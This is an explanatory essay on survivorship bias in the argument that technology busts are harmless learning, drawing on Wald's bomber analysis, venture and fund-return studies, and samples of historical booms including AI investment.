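# Survivorship bias in arguments that technology busts are harmless learning

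## The claim that technology busts are harmless learning

In a technology boom, money and effort pour into a new technology faster than its proven uses justify. A bust is the collapse of prices, firms or funding that ends the boom. According to Goldfarb and Kirsch's *Bubbles and Crashes*, an index of four hundred internet stocks rose tenfold during the dot-com boom, between the end of 1997 and March 2000, and then lost 80% of its value in nine months. People usually call the whole episode a bubble, and they have usually meant it as a criticism.

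Many investors and technologists now take a kinder view of technology busts. They say that the people who bought at the top lose their money, while everyone else keeps the cables, the inventions and the experience. Some conclude that people should experiment aggressively now, because past failures were bearable and instructive. We call this the harmless-learning argument.

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, gave a short version of this claim on 3 October 2025 at Italian Tech Week in Turin. According to The Singju Post's transcript, he called the rush into AI an "industrial" bubble, as opposed to a "financial" one. He said a banking crisis like that of 2008 is just bad, but an industrial bubble leaves behind inventions that benefit society once the winners are clear. His example was the biotechnology boom of the 1990s, in which he said investors as a group lost money, "but we did get a couple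 of life saving drugs". He said much the same of the firms that laid fibre-optic cable and went bankrupt. He also granted that in such a period every experiment gets funding and investors have trouble telling good ideas from bad ones.

For the biotech example, Paoli (2025), in *Jeff Bezos agrees with OpenAI's Sam Altman*, cites a 2004 Wall Street Journal report that public biotech companies had accumulated net losses of more than $40 billion. That figure comes from the companies' accounts, so it does not measure what shareholders lost when prices fell. Many firms that had gone public during the boom went bankrupt or sold themselves for a fraction of their starting value. Nobody in the exchange gave a figure for the drugs. Paoli also reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted the AI boom would be a large net gain for the economy whether or not it was a bubble, and that Mark Zuckerberg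 of Meta said he would rather "misspend a couple hundred billion dollars" than be late to superintelligence. Bezos, Altman and Zuckerberg all have large stakes in AI, so their confidence is weak evidence, and the argument has to rest on the history they appeal to.

### Survivorship bias and Wald's bombers

The results of past booms that are easiest to see are the ones that lasted, such as buried cable, drugs that reached pharmacies, and Amazon. A selection effect is a distortion that arises when something related to what we want to measure has filtered the cases we see. Survivorship bias is the selection effect in which we see only the cases that lasted or succeeded.

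The usual illustration of survivorship bias comes from the Second World War. Abraham Wald was a mathematician in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, which answered technical questions for the American military. In the popular story, officers notice that returning bombers have most of their holes in the fuselage and propose to put armour there. Wald tells them to armour the engines instead, because the planes hit in the engines did not return.

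The mathematician Bill Casselman checked this in *The Legend of Abraham Wald* and found eight highly technical memoranda that give no advice about armour, and "very little evidence for the best bits". He softened his verdict in a postscript. Wald's colleague W. Allen Wallis had recalled in print that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits on returning planes, and that Wald worked out how vulnerable each part was by reasoning about the planes that had not returned. So the core of the story holds up, but the confrontation with the officers is probably an embellishment. Liu (2025), in *That Survivorship Bias Plane*, traced the famous picture of a plane covered in red dots to Cameron Moll, who made it around 2005 and showed it in talks about web skills.

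What Wald did is more useful than the legend, because he found a way to estimate the missing cases. Wald (1980), in *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, a reprint of the memoranda, takes an example with 400 planes, of which 380 return: 320 untouched, 32 with one hit, 20 with two, 4 with three, 2 with four and 2 with five. Twenty planes are gone and nobody can count the holes in them. Suppose that enemy fire brought down all twenty, and that a plane survives each hit with the same probability, q. The planes that came back with two hits are then a fraction q² of all the planes that two shots found (counting shots that would have found a plane already falling). Dividing their share of the fleet by q² restores the lost ones. If we do this for every number of hits, the results must add up to the share of planes that took any hit, which is 20%:

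0.08/q + 0.05/q² + 0.01/q³ + 0.005/q⁴ + 0.005/q⁵ = 0.20

The solution is q ≈ 0.85, so a single hit brings a plane down about 15% of the time.

Another made-up example in the memoranda compares hits on different parts of the plane. The engines account for 26.9% of the exposed area but only 19.3% of the hits on returning planes, while the fuselage accounts for 34.6% of the area and 38.6% of the hits. If shots land evenly across the plane, the missing engine hits are on planes that didn't return. Wald multiplies the overall chance of surviving a hit, 0.85, by 0.193/0.269 to get a 0.61 chance of surviving an engine hit. The same calculation for the fuselage gives 0.95. An engine hit therefore downs the plane 39% of the time and a fuselage hit 5% of the time, although the returning planes had twice as many hits on the fuselage as on the engines.

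Wald needed the number of planes that had set out and a reasonable assumption about where shots land. He could not get either from the returning planes, but Wallis said Wald had good evidence for the assumption.

### Where the favourable view of bubbles comes from

The economist Carlota Perez supplied the standard history in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), published during the downturn after the dot-com crash. She counts five technological revolutions since the 1770s: the industrial revolution, steam and railways, steel and heavy engineering, oil and mass production, and information technology. Each begins with an installation period, in which overexcited speculators pay for far more new infrastructure than sober investors would. When the bubble pops, a deployment period follows, in which the rest of the economy learns to use what the speculators built. Perez called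 the frenzy "a powerful force in propagating the technological revolution". Ben Thompson quotes the passage containing this line at length in Stratechery, his newsletter on the technology business.

Perez attaches conditions that do not appear in Bezos's version. In *What Is AI's Place in History?*, Perez (2024) writes that creative destruction has many victims, and that a golden age follows a crash only if governments shape markets and bring in suitable institutions. Wladawsky-Berger (2024), who has been in touch with her since 2005, repeatedly asked her when the digital revolution would enter its deployment period. She kept answering that neither the dot-com crash nor the housing crash later that decade had brought the necessary correction. She also sees AI as a late development within the digital revolution, comparable to the arrival of plastics midway through the age of mass production.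 If so, AI would not necessarily have a bubble and a golden age of its own.

The technology investors Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber go further than Perez. In their book *Boom: Bubbles and the End of Stagnation* (2024), they distinguish inflection bubbles from mean-reversion bubbles. In an inflection bubble, investors bet that the future will differ greatly from the past, as buyers of Amazon shares did in the 1990s. In a mean-reversion bubble, such as the one in American subprime mortgages, investors bet on much smaller differences, and the bubble does more damage.

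Their case for inflection bubbles is partly about coordination. When one group spends heavily on a vision of the future, it lowers the risk for others who want to build a related part of it. Internet providers and search engines made online shops a better idea, the shops made advertising more profitable, and advertising paid for free content that made people want an internet connection.

They also praise bubbles for running trial and error in parallel. In City Journal's *Bubbles and Innovation*, Hobart gives the example of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb. (The book treats government megaprojects and bubbles as closely related.) Nobody knew which bomb design or method of producing fissile material would work, so the project tried several at once. With a smaller budget, its leaders might have tried only one method and chosen the wrong one. Hobart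 adds that "we really lucked out" that the bomb was physically possible at all.

Reviewers have been friendly but not fully convinced. Bayesian Investor's review *Boom* (2024) rates Hobart and Huber's claim that bubbles are good as somewhat true, partly because they redefine "bubble" in ways that help make it true. Hobart and Huber also draw their cases from successes. The publisher's description of their book, also titled *Boom*, says they track some of the most significant breakthroughs of the past hundred years, including the Apollo programme, fracking and Bitcoin, and work backwards to how such progress arises.

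In November 2025 Ben Thompson combined the two lines of thought in Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles*. He credits Perez with showing that bubbles install physical capacity, and Hobart and Huber with showing that they also create what he calls cognitive capacity, meaning many inventions that arrive together because so many people are working on related problems at once. One of his examples is XMLHttpRequest, browser code that Microsoft introduced in 1999 while it was trying to beat its rival Netscape. The code let a web page fetch new data without reloading, which made it practical to do office work in a browser and, over the following years, weakened the dominance of Microsoft's own Windows. In Thompson's view the boom produced this, even though no investor in a dot-com share was paying for it.

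Thompson fully expects the AI boom to end in a recession and many bankruptcies, but he thinks it is worth having. Jacob Weisberg observed in the New York Review of Books in March 2026 that people now believe in the bubble itself. Hobart would be unlikely to object. When Thompson asked him whether *Boom* was an exhortation, he said yes, and that he wanted readers to quit their jobs halfway through the book and start something crazy.

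### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

The argument also comes from the work of Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley who wrote about chemicals, drugs and nuclear reactors rather than investors. He asked whether a society becomes safer by preventing accidents or by having them and learning from them.

In *Trial Without Error*, a letter written days after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Wildavsky (1979) objects to the rule that nobody may try a new technology without a guarantee that it will do no harm. "Without error there is no learning", he writes, and the steam engine would never have passed such a test. He argues that first models are rarely reliable, so pioneers suffer from the early mistakes and later users get the corrected version.

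His book *Searching for Safety* (1988) turned this into a theory. It contrasts two strategies. Under anticipation, a central authority tries to predict dangers and prevent them before they do damage. Resilience is the capacity to cope with dangers after they have appeared and to bounce back. Wildavsky thought that modern societies had put far too much into anticipation, and Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, sets out his three main reasons:

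- Nobody can be certain in advance about what a new technology will do. Most of the dangers that people imagine will turn out not to be the real ones, and guarding against them uses up resources that a society will want when a real one arrives.
- Safety and harm come bundled in the same objects. Whoever bans a new drug because of its side effects also bans the cures.
- The stability of a whole depends on its parts taking risks. Wildavsky called this the rule of sacrifice, and he used it, among other things, to argue against governments rescuing large firms from failure.

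He added that wealth itself protects people, because a rich society has spare capacity to absorb a shock. Hidden Cove's *Carrying the Fire* quotes him as saying "Richer is safer and poorer is sicker". Anything that slows growth in the name of safety therefore also takes away some safety.

Wildavsky did set limits on relying on resilience. By Short's account, he preferred anticipation where people can predict the danger well and know what to do about it, and resilience otherwise. He wrote of sampling the unknown "in small doses". The 1979 letter says that relying on resilience alone would overload a society's ability to respond, so the society should still guard against the most likely or most dangerous evils. It also says that he would want to limit nuclear power if it seemed likely to dominate the energy industry, since resilience depends on having other sources to fall back on. *The Prophylactic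 Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) describes a situation so precarious that the slightest error could spread into a catastrophe, and says that we would then need to anticipate the difficulties from which we could not recover.

Some of these limits conflict. The rule in the 1988 book is based on how much people know about a danger, while the 1978 essay's is based on whether they could recover from it. When people know little about a danger and could not recover from it, the book's rule calls for resilience and the essay's calls for anticipation.

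Short thought Wildavsky went too far in inferring, from society getting safer even as new hazards arrive, that new things must bring more safety than danger. Some of the improvement came from governments monitoring public health, the kind of anticipatory work Wildavsky wanted less of. Short also complained that he counted total benefits and harms but said little about who gets which. Even Katzman's sympathetic review in the *Cato Journal* (1988) concluded that good risk management involves both strategies, and that the real policy question is how to balance them.

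### The argument step by step

Few people who use the harmless-learning argument spell it out. Put together from the sources above, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Past busts were affordable. Investors lost money, and society could bear the loss.
2. The booms that people remember are representative of booms in general.
3. The failures taught people something that they could use in later attempts.
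4. People could undo the failures, in the sense that they could repair the damage and try again.
5. The new technology resembles the old ones in these respects.
6. Therefore people should experiment aggressively with it.

"Affordable" here means affordable for society as a whole. Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Bubble* acknowledges that those who bought at the wrong time ended up in the poorhouse, but says we are all better off for their investments. In Hobart and Huber's version, as summarised in The New Atlantis' *Are We Under-Bubbled?*, a few massive successes more than pay for the rest. That claim is about a total, so checking it would require adding up the losses as well as the gains.

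In Wald's terms, the premise about remembered booms amounts to assuming that the returning planes look like the whole fleet. Its defenders have some support, because failed companies do leave records. An essay published by the investment firm a16z points out that some of the most detailed business books are about disasters such as Enron and Theranos, whose former employees had plenty of time and a strong incentive to talk.

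Pets.com, which failed to sell dog food over the internet, is a favourite example of the claim that people learn from failures. Arena Magazine's *Bubbling Up* quotes Hobart and Huber's observation that a later company, Chewy, does the same thing and is worth billions. The same passage says that the number of internet users rose from 16 million in 1995 to 300 million in 2000. The example supports the claim only if Chewy learned from Pets.com, and Chewy may just have started when there were enough customers.

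Bezos offered his own company as a case of recovery. Amazon's shares fell from $113 to $6 in the crash, while its customer numbers and gross profits rose every month. The business was sound and it survived, so its recovery doesn't show what happened to the companies that failed.

Thompson himself questions whether AI resembles the earlier technologies. Fibre and railways stay useful for decades, but AI companies spend much of their money on chips that they write off over about five years. He hopes the lasting benefit will come from the chip factories and power stations instead.

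### From lost money to physical harm

The list above leaves the kind of failure unspecified, and the people who supply its premises mean different kinds. A bust is a financial failure, in which someone loses money or a firm closes. In a physical failure, a technology injures people or damages things they depend on, as when a reactor leaks or a drug poisons a patient. Either can happen without the other. For example, the companies that laid too much fibre went bankrupt, but the cable injured nobody.

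The same vocabulary is used for financial and physical risk, which makes it easy to pass from one to the other. Bezos says that every experiment gets funded, meaning start-ups whose investors lose their stake if they fail. In Wildavsky's account of trial and error, the trial may be a new chemical and the error may be an illness. His rule of sacrifice, that parts must run risks for the sake of the whole, covers both bankrupt firms and dangerous technologies. In a passage that Thompson quotes, Hobart and Huber see a single aversion to risk "almost everywhere", in finance and politics as well as in science and technology. A reader who agrees that investors should be bolder can easily conclude that engineers should be too.

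But the ways societies make financial failure bearable do much less for physical failure. Katzman notes that economic development depended on institutions such as corporations and insurance, which spread losses so that people as a whole can take more risks. Shareholders choose their risk and can lose only what they invested, whereas people living near a reactor may not have chosen theirs, and compensation does not restore their health. Short had such people in mind when he doubted that vague future benefits would reassure those whom other people's errors might harm.

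Bezos's biotech example shows the difference. Investors went through trial and error, funding many companies and losing money on most of them. Patients did not, because regulators forbid the sale of a new drug until its maker has shown that it is safe. Hidden Cove gives this rule as a standard example of what Wildavsky calls anticipation. The boom that Bezos remembers as a good one therefore had strict rules for medicines alongside loose rules for investment.

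Accepting that AI investors can afford to lose everything they have put in does not commit someone to a view on iterative deployment, the practice of releasing an AI system in order to learn from what goes wrong. The argument for busts supports that practice only if its premises about losses, learning and repair also hold for physical failures. Perez, Thompson and Bezos offer evidence about money. Only Wildavsky argues that the premises hold for physical failures, and he argued it for risks taken in small doses, with alternatives to fall back on.

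## How failures drop out of the record of technology booms

The harmless-learning argument depends on remembered booms being typical of all booms. But a technology has to pass a series of filters before anyone can remember its boom. Somebody has to try it, investors have to fund it, and the companies behind it usually have to list their shares on a stock market. The technology then has to boom and leave behind something people can point to, and someone has to write about it.

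Which filters matter depends on the question. To study how booms turn out, a researcher can start from every technology that boomed, so only the last two filters can distort the answer. But the argument concludes that people should experiment aggressively, and most experiments never lead to a boom. To judge that conclusion, we would need to know about everything people tried.

### Tried, funded and listed

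Ideas that nobody tries leave almost no trace. Some would have been valuable, which is why Wildavsky worried about too much caution. Others would have done harm, and a dangerous drug that a regulator blocks before sale never appears in the record as a disaster. Nobody can say in general which kind is more common. But where regulators have been strict, the record of what people tried will look safer than the same risk-taking would be without them.

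Most inventions that people do develop also disappear. Astebro (2003) examined 1,091 inventions and found that only 7 to 9% reached the market. Of the 75 that did, 60% lost money and six returned more than 1,400%. Shoppers could have seen at most those 75, and business historians would probably notice the six. Some failures do leave a record in patents, but few people learn about technology by reading unused ones. IESE Insight reports that patent filings reached a record 3.7 million worldwide in 2024, and that companies never use many of the patents they file.

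The record of start-up values leans towards success because outsiders learn what a start-up is worth when it raises money, is acquired or goes public. All of these are more likely after its value has risen. Cochrane (2005), in *The risk and return of venture capital*, found that investments which reached a public listing or an acquisition had returned 698% on average. After correcting for investments whose value he could not observe, he estimated an average return of 59% a year, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because the 698% covers the whole time from investment to exit. The average log return, which is closer to what a typical project earned, fell from 108% to 15% a year.

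Cochrane gives an extreme example. Suppose every company goes public at the moment its value has grown tenfold. Every measurable return is then tenfold, whatever happened to the companies that never went public, so the measured returns reflect only the rule for going public, not how good the investments were. But if we also know how many companies started, and that 10% of them went public within a year, then we know that the best 10% of one-year returns were at least tenfold. Cochrane could estimate the rest of the distribution by tracking how many of the companies that started had left the sample at each age.

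### Boomed, left something behind, written about

Few new things become popular enough for anyone to study their rise and fall. *The Effect of Selection Bias in Studies of Fads and Fashions* (Denrell and Kovács, 2015) included the flops by counting mentions of the 662,868 words that first appeared in the New York Times archive in 1990 or later. About 63% of them were mentioned only once, and only 3.28% were mentioned ten or more times in a year. The archive is a rough guide, since it includes misspellings and a mention is only a sign of interest, but it shows that studies of fashions cover only a small, unusually popular fraction of new things.

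Denrell and Kovács also found that studying only the most popular cases exaggerates momentum. In their simulations, a recent rise in popularity seemed to cause further rises even when it had no effect. Hobart and Huber's point about coordination is that one group's enthusiasm encourages others to build related things. That may well be true, but anyone who looks only at technologies that took off will overestimate how reliably early excitement leads to more.

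Pellon, a blogger who thinks that AI may be both a bubble and a useful technology, lists several technologies that this kind of history leaves out:

- Nuclear-powered aircraft attracted heavy investment in the 1950s and 1960s but never flew commercially, so there was no market that could boom.
- Cold fusion caused intense excitement in 1989, and the field collapsed when other researchers could not reproduce the results.
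- Concorde, the supersonic airliner, worked but did not make economic sense.
- The Segway scooter was going to transform cities, and found a modest niche.
- Google Glass, a headset with a camera, was supposed to be the next computing platform. CNRS News reports that production stopped in January 2015 because of its price and the public's hostility.

Pellon suggests distinguishing good booms from bad ones by whether the technology already worked. Railways, for example, moved goods before the railway mania, whereas nobody replicated cold fusion. This is a sensible check, but Concorde, the Segway and Google Glass also worked and still failed commercially.

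The next filter is whether the boom left something behind. This filter probably biases the record in favour of booms the most, because leaving something useful behind is a large part of what makes a boom good. Bezos could point to fibre-optic cable and life-saving drugs, while someone arguing the opposite about cold fusion would have no product to point to.

Historians have also written little about failed innovations. In 1959 Howard Mumford Jones urged historians of technology to study them, because otherwise technical change would look like a straight path from one success to the next. Bauer's *Failed innovations* (2013) reports that others repeated the request for decades before a few scholars took it up in the late 1980s. Pinch and Bijker's *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984) cites someone else's count of only 9 articles on failed innovations in 25 volumes of the journal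 *Technology and Culture*. Part of the reason is convenience, since researchers tend to study practices that spread widely because more data about them exist, according to *Selective Sampling of Empirical Settings in Organizational Studies* (2008).

Even a history of a success can leave out how close it came to failing. Pinch and Bijker give the example of Bakelite, an early synthetic plastic. For about ten years after the Bakelite process was published in 1909, hardly anyone recognised what the material could do, and its prospects got worse during the First World War. Then in 1918 sellers dumped wartime stocks of phenol, one of its ingredients, and Bakelite became cheap enough to compete. Pinch and Bijker wonder whether it would have become important otherwise. Many histories leave out the phenol and begin with Bakelite's excellent properties, as if these explained its success, so readers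 come away thinking that good inventions win.

### How large the bias can be

We can work out exactly how far a set of filters distorts an average. Let V be the net value of an episode, with its costs subtracted from its benefits. Let S equal 1 if the episode enters the record and 0 if it does not. Then:

recorded average of V − true average of V = Cov(V, S) / P(S = 1)

The covariance, Cov(V, S), is positive when more valuable episodes are more likely to enter the record, and negative when less valuable ones are. P(S = 1) is the share of all episodes that enter it. The formula follows from the definition of an average, since the recorded average is E[VS]/E[S], where E means the average over all episodes. Subtracting E[V] gives (E[VS] − E[V]E[S])/E[S], whose numerator is the covariance. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, uses this identity to study surveys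 and stresses that it is exact and needs no assumption about how cases entered the sample. The identity does require the recorded values to be correct.

Here is an example with invented numbers. There have been 100 booms, of which 30 were good and 70 were bad.

| | Booms | Value of each | Chance of entering the record | Booms in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 30 | +10 | 0.9 | 27 |
| Bad | 70 | −5 | 0.2 | 14 |

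All 100 booms are worth 300 − 350 = −50, so the true average is −0.5. The 41 booms in the record are worth 270 − 70 = 200, so the recorded average is about +4.9. Someone who studied the record carefully would conclude that booms do a lot of good, when on average they do slight harm. The identity gives the same gap of about 5.4 between the two averages, since the covariance is 2.0 − (−0.5 × 0.41) = 2.205, and 2.205 / 0.41 is about 5.4.

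Much less than this would change the sign. With these values, the record looks favourable once a good boom is about 17% more likely than a bad one to enter it. Several mild filters can also combine into a strong one, because a boom has to pass all of them. If good booms are twice as likely as bad ones to leave visible remains, and those remains then make historians twice as likely to study a good boom, good booms are four times as likely to enter the record.

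Reading more history does not help if the extra books come through the same filters. Meng argues that more data with the same bias makes people surer of a wrong answer, and he uses polling before the 2016 American presidential election as an example. He estimates that the correlation between being a Trump voter and appearing in a large survey's data was only about −0.005, so Trump voters were very slightly less likely to appear. Even so, 2.3 million answers gathered this way would give an estimate no more accurate than a properly random sample of about 400 people.

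### Why boldness looks good among survivors

Missing failures distort averages, and they also mislead people who study successes to find out what caused them. Denrell (2003), in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, looks at managers who learn by watching other companies. They can watch only companies that still exist, and books and the business press favour the most successful of those. Denrell shows that this "undersampling of failure" can make risky practices look good even if they have no effect on performance.

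Suppose that 100 cautious companies each earn 5% a year. Another 100 companies bet everything on a single product, and half of them earn 25% while the other half lose 15%. Both groups average 5%, but the companies that lost 15% close. A researcher who studies the survivors finds that the companies with a single product earn 25% and the cautious ones earn 5%, and concludes that focus raises returns. Denrell argues that, for the same reason, unreliable and poorly informed practices will look better among survivors than reliable and informed ones.

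Krakovsky (2004), in an article for Stanford's business school, describes how Denrell got the idea. A seminar speaker said people who had founded several companies were unusually persistent and could win support for projects most people doubted. Denrell thought one would also need these qualities "in order to fail spectacularly". A bad idea loses the most money when its owner refuses to give up and persuades others to fund it.

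Much of the advice to be bold in a boom comes from people whose own bets paid off. A conference is more likely to invite the founder of Amazon than the founder of Pets.com. Denrell's result shows that we would hear the same advice from survivors whether or not boldness worked, so their advice is weak evidence that boldness works, though it could still be right.

Krakovsky also reports a bias that better data would not remove. Denrell says that people call the same decision visionary if it worked and reckless if it failed.

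Studies of investment funds had a similar problem. By the early 1990s, there was evidence that funds that had done well tended to keep doing well, which suggested that some managers had skill. Brown and colleagues (1992), in *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies*, showed that studying only surviving funds can produce this pattern by itself, and that the effect can be strong enough to account for the evidence. *J Shape of Performance Persistence* explains that this can happen when some funds' results vary more than others'.

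In a simple version, cautious funds earn nothing each year. Risky funds gain or lose 20% on a coin toss, and any fund that loses closes and is dropped from the database. After two years, the only risky funds left are those that won both tosses. In the database, every fund that did well in the first year also did well in the second, although nobody had any skill.

The effect of leaving out closed funds depends on the rule for closing them. Suppose instead that a risky fund closes only if it loses both tosses. The surviving funds that lost in the first year all won in the second, while the first-year winners did no better than chance, so the database seems to show that bad funds recover and overtake good ones. *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (2002) cites evidence that American funds tend to close after several years of poor results. In its data, looking only at survivors weakened the evidence that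 good performance lasts. It still made the average fund look too good, and this bias grew with the length of the sample, from 0.07% a year in one-year samples to 1% a year in samples longer than 15 years.

### Failures that attract books

Hobart reasonably replies that disasters such as Enron get detailed books too. In the essay a16z published, he adds that commentary increases when a bubble bursts and finance produces thorough records. Historians can still find out who paid how much for shares in the South Sea Company, whose bubble burst 300 years ago, although they know far less about what its managers were thinking. Hobart especially values memos in which investors explain a purchase, because a memo that turned out to be wrong records the assumptions behind the mistake.

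If he is right, the covariance could be negative. With the chances in the invented example swapped, bad booms have a 0.9 chance of entering the record and good ones a 0.2 chance. The record then contains 63 bad booms and 6 good ones, and its average is −3.7. A historian who relied on this record would think that booms do far more harm than they do.

Most failures that attract books are spectacular, though. Vaclav Smil's *Invention and Innovation* is a history of failed inventions, and Physics World's *Exercising caution in the face of techno optimism* describes how he sorts them into those that proved problematic, those that did not fulfil their promise, and those nobody has yet achieved. He picks a handful of infamous examples of each. The thousand or so inventions in Astebro's sample that never reached a market are unlikely to appear in such a book. Share records and investment memos also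 mainly cover money, so they are much less useful for studying failures that injured people.

Failures can also drop out when people choose which examples to cite. Meng counts an analyst's choice of data as part of how the sample is selected. An argument whose only examples are railways, fibre-optic cable and Amazon is still biased, even if there are many good books about Theranos.

The recorded cases alone cannot show which filter has the larger effect. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) makes the same point about surveys. If someone knows the true average from another source, they can use the identity to work out the selection bias. *Big data, big problems* (2021) describes researchers who did this by comparing surveys of COVID-19 vaccination with official data on how many people had received the vaccine, but there are no official figures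 for the net value of technology booms.

The alternative is to list cases without regard to how they turned out, then follow every one. Denrell and Kovács did this with words. A historian could take every technology that met a fixed definition of a boom in some period, judge how each one turned out, and count how many of the good and bad ones appear in the usual histories. This would give the two chances in the invented example, that a good boom enters the record and that a bad one does. The historian could then correct the record as Wald did, by dividing the number of recorded booms of each kind by their chance of being recorded. Dividing 27 good booms by 0.9 gives 30, and dividing 14 bad ones by 0.2 gives 70. The method fails for any outcome that has no chance of entering the record, such as a disaster that leaves nobody to write about it.

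### What a biased sample does not prove

Even if the remembered booms are better than average, booms may still be beneficial on the whole. If 60 of the 100 hypothetical booms had been good and 40 bad, and their chances of entering the record were unchanged, the recorded average would be about +8.1 and the true average +4. The record would overstate the average benefit by a factor of about two.

Average returns can stay positive even when failures are counted, and this seems to be true of venture capital. Cochrane's correction for selection was very large but still left a very high return of 59%. *The New Risk and Return of Venture Capital* (2023), which also corrects for selection, puts the expected return from 2010 to 2022 at about 38% a year. Most of the inventions Astebro studied failed, but investing in all of them would have earned 11.4% a year, more than a safe investment but less than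 early-stage venture funds over the long run. These figures leave out what the rest of society gained or lost, so they do not settle whether booms are worth having.

Corrections for survivorship bias can also go too far. *Inference About Survivors* argues that the usual adjustment generally marks down surviving assets too much. Linnainmaa (2010), in *Reverse Survivorship Bias*, finds that fund managers can look less skilled than they were even in databases that include every dead fund. Funds tend to close after poor results, which are partly bad luck, and a closed fund has no chance for its luck to even out. The average fund in his data returned 0.71% a year less than its market risk would explain, but he estimates that its true figure was 0.05% more. The higher figure is a fairer measure of the managers' skill, but investors still bore the losses.

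Some technologies that people gave up on might have succeeded with more time. A full list of them would show what the failures cost, but it could make some of the ideas look worse than they were. Bakelite, which went on to succeed, would be on that list if its makers had given up in 1917.

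## What wider samples of booms show

A few researchers have used a set rule to choose which technologies to list, then looked up what happened to each one. Their lists are still incomplete, but they include technologies that nobody tells stories about.

The problem that Denrell found in studies of successful companies also affects studies of bubbles. Goldfarb and Kirsch argue in *Bubbles and Crashes* that understanding what causes bubbles requires studying technologies that could have had one but did not. They found no earlier study that had done this systematically.

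### Three lists of technologies

Goldfarb and Kirsch chose 58 major innovations from between 1850 and 1970, drawing on the literature on long waves, which tries to explain decades-long swings in the economy by the arrival of major inventions. They used old newspapers and business histories to find out how companies sold each innovation and who invested. The list runs from vulcanised rubber to the hovercraft, according to the University of Maryland's *New Book Identifies Four-Factor Model for Predicting Next Crash* (2019). After developing an explanation for why only some of the 58 had bubbles, they tried it on 30 newer technologies, such as the internet, liquid crystal displays and keyhole surgery, which brought the total to 88 technologies over about a century and a half.

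Wider samples of technologies show that even major ones do not always have a bubble. During the radio bubble, shares in RCA, the leading American radio company, rose from $43 in January 1926 to $568 in September 1929, then fell to $15 in 1932. The laser and polyester came into wide use without a boom and bust.

Alina Sorescu, Sorin Sorescu and two colleagues looked for bubbles in the shares of the companies behind 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000. *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (2018) defines a bubble as a rapid rise in share prices followed by a decline. The researchers detected bubbles for about 73% of the innovations, or about 37, according to *A study of 175 years of stock market activity* (2018), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS.

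The largest list is William Gildea's, which covers nearly 800 technologies over three centuries. *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) reports that he found about 200 booms that required building factories, power stations or networks. Three in four of these ended in a bust, including the booms in British bicycle making in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s. In the busts, share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak.

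The 73% is the share of major innovations that had a bubble, while the three in four is the share of buildout booms that ended badly. Most of the technologies Gildea studied never had a buildout boom. Three-quarters of 200 booms is 150, so fewer than one in five of his technologies can have gone through a buildout boom and bust. That share is lower than 73% partly because he counted only booms that needed construction, and probably also because his much longer list presumably includes many lesser technologies.

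The 58% figure describes only the busts. Half of the 150 or so busts, or a bit more than a third of all the buildout booms, had a fall at least that large. The dot-com crash was worse than the typical bust in Gildea's data. The Nasdaq index, which contained many technology companies, lost nearly 77% between March 2000 and September 2002, and it did not regain its earlier value, adjusted for inflation, until January 2018.

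Gildea's full study, *Borrowed Time*, was published for professionals who follow the AI economy and is mainly useful for judging when investors are likely to lose money. Warren and Gildea think AI resembles past busts in two ways: investors can buy shares in companies that do nothing but AI, and outside money, much of it debt, is paying for the construction. They see one difference, because past busts came after companies had built ahead of paying customers. They estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. That revenue would have to grow by 64% a year to cover the data centres that companies have committed to for the next two years.

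Most defenders of the harmless-learning argument expect a bust, so high odds of one do not refute the argument. Thompson could accept every number in these studies, because they measure how prices moved and his claim is about what remained afterwards.

### Deciding what counts as a bubble

The number of bubbles in a sample also depends on the definition. Sorescu and her colleagues count any rapid rise and decline in prices. Goldfarb and Kirsch call that a boom and bust episode, and reserve "bubble" for episodes in which investors behaved foolishly. In practice, they call an episode a bubble if many novices were investing and there was an identifiable story about why prices would keep rising. If investors had good reasons for paying high prices, they made a sensible bet that turned out badly, and there may be nothing for a government to prevent.

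The early telephone shows how hard it can be to apply such a definition. *Bubbles and Crashes* recounts that in mid-1879 Alexander Graham Bell's company could get only $50 each for shares with a face value of $100. Then it settled its legal dispute with Western Union, the leading telegraph company, and within months it sold the last of those shares for $600 each. The buyers may have been foolish or may have been responding sensibly to the news that Bell no longer had a powerful competitor. Goldfarb and Kirsch cannot tell, because the surviving sources do not show who bought the shares or why.

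No index of telephone shares existed for the following decade, so they compiled one from Boston newspapers. The price rose from $145 in October 1881 to $296 in March 1883, fell to $150 by the summer of 1884, and later recovered to between $200 and $230. A researcher who counted every fall of about half as a bust would include this one. But patent lawsuits, which the company later won, may have caused the fall.

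The definition of a bust affects what these samples show about booms. A loose definition includes ordinary setbacks at healthy companies, which makes busts look common and mild, while a strict one leaves mainly the spectacular cases.

### What makes a bubble likely

Goldfarb and Kirsch identify four factors that together make a bubble more likely:

- **Uncertainty about who will profit.** In the early 1920s nobody knew whether the money in radio would come from broadcasting, from radio sets or from broadcasting equipment. Investors with different theories could all find something to buy.
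- **Pure plays.** These are companies whose fortunes depend closely on the new technology, such as Tesla for electric cars. If the public cannot buy shares in any such company, then no stock market bubble can form around the technology.
- **A story that brings investors' beliefs into line.** After Charles Lindbergh flew across the Atlantic in 1927, 127 airline and aircraft-related companies offered shares to the public.
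- **Novice investors.** In the early 1990s, venture capitalists with less than five years in the business made 10% of venture investments. By 2000, newcomers made 40%.

Their best illustration is electric street lighting, because two cities got the same technology and only one had a bubble. In April 1879 the inventor Charles Brush lit a public square in Cleveland, Ohio, with twelve arc lamps. The demonstration caused great excitement, and nobody yet knew whether companies would make money by selling lamps or electricity. Brush raised money from the city's business elite, who seem to have wanted to hold their shares for the long run. Cleveland had no stock exchange until 1900. Perhaps forty dubious promoters tried to fund electric lighting companies there, but there is little evidence that they raised much.

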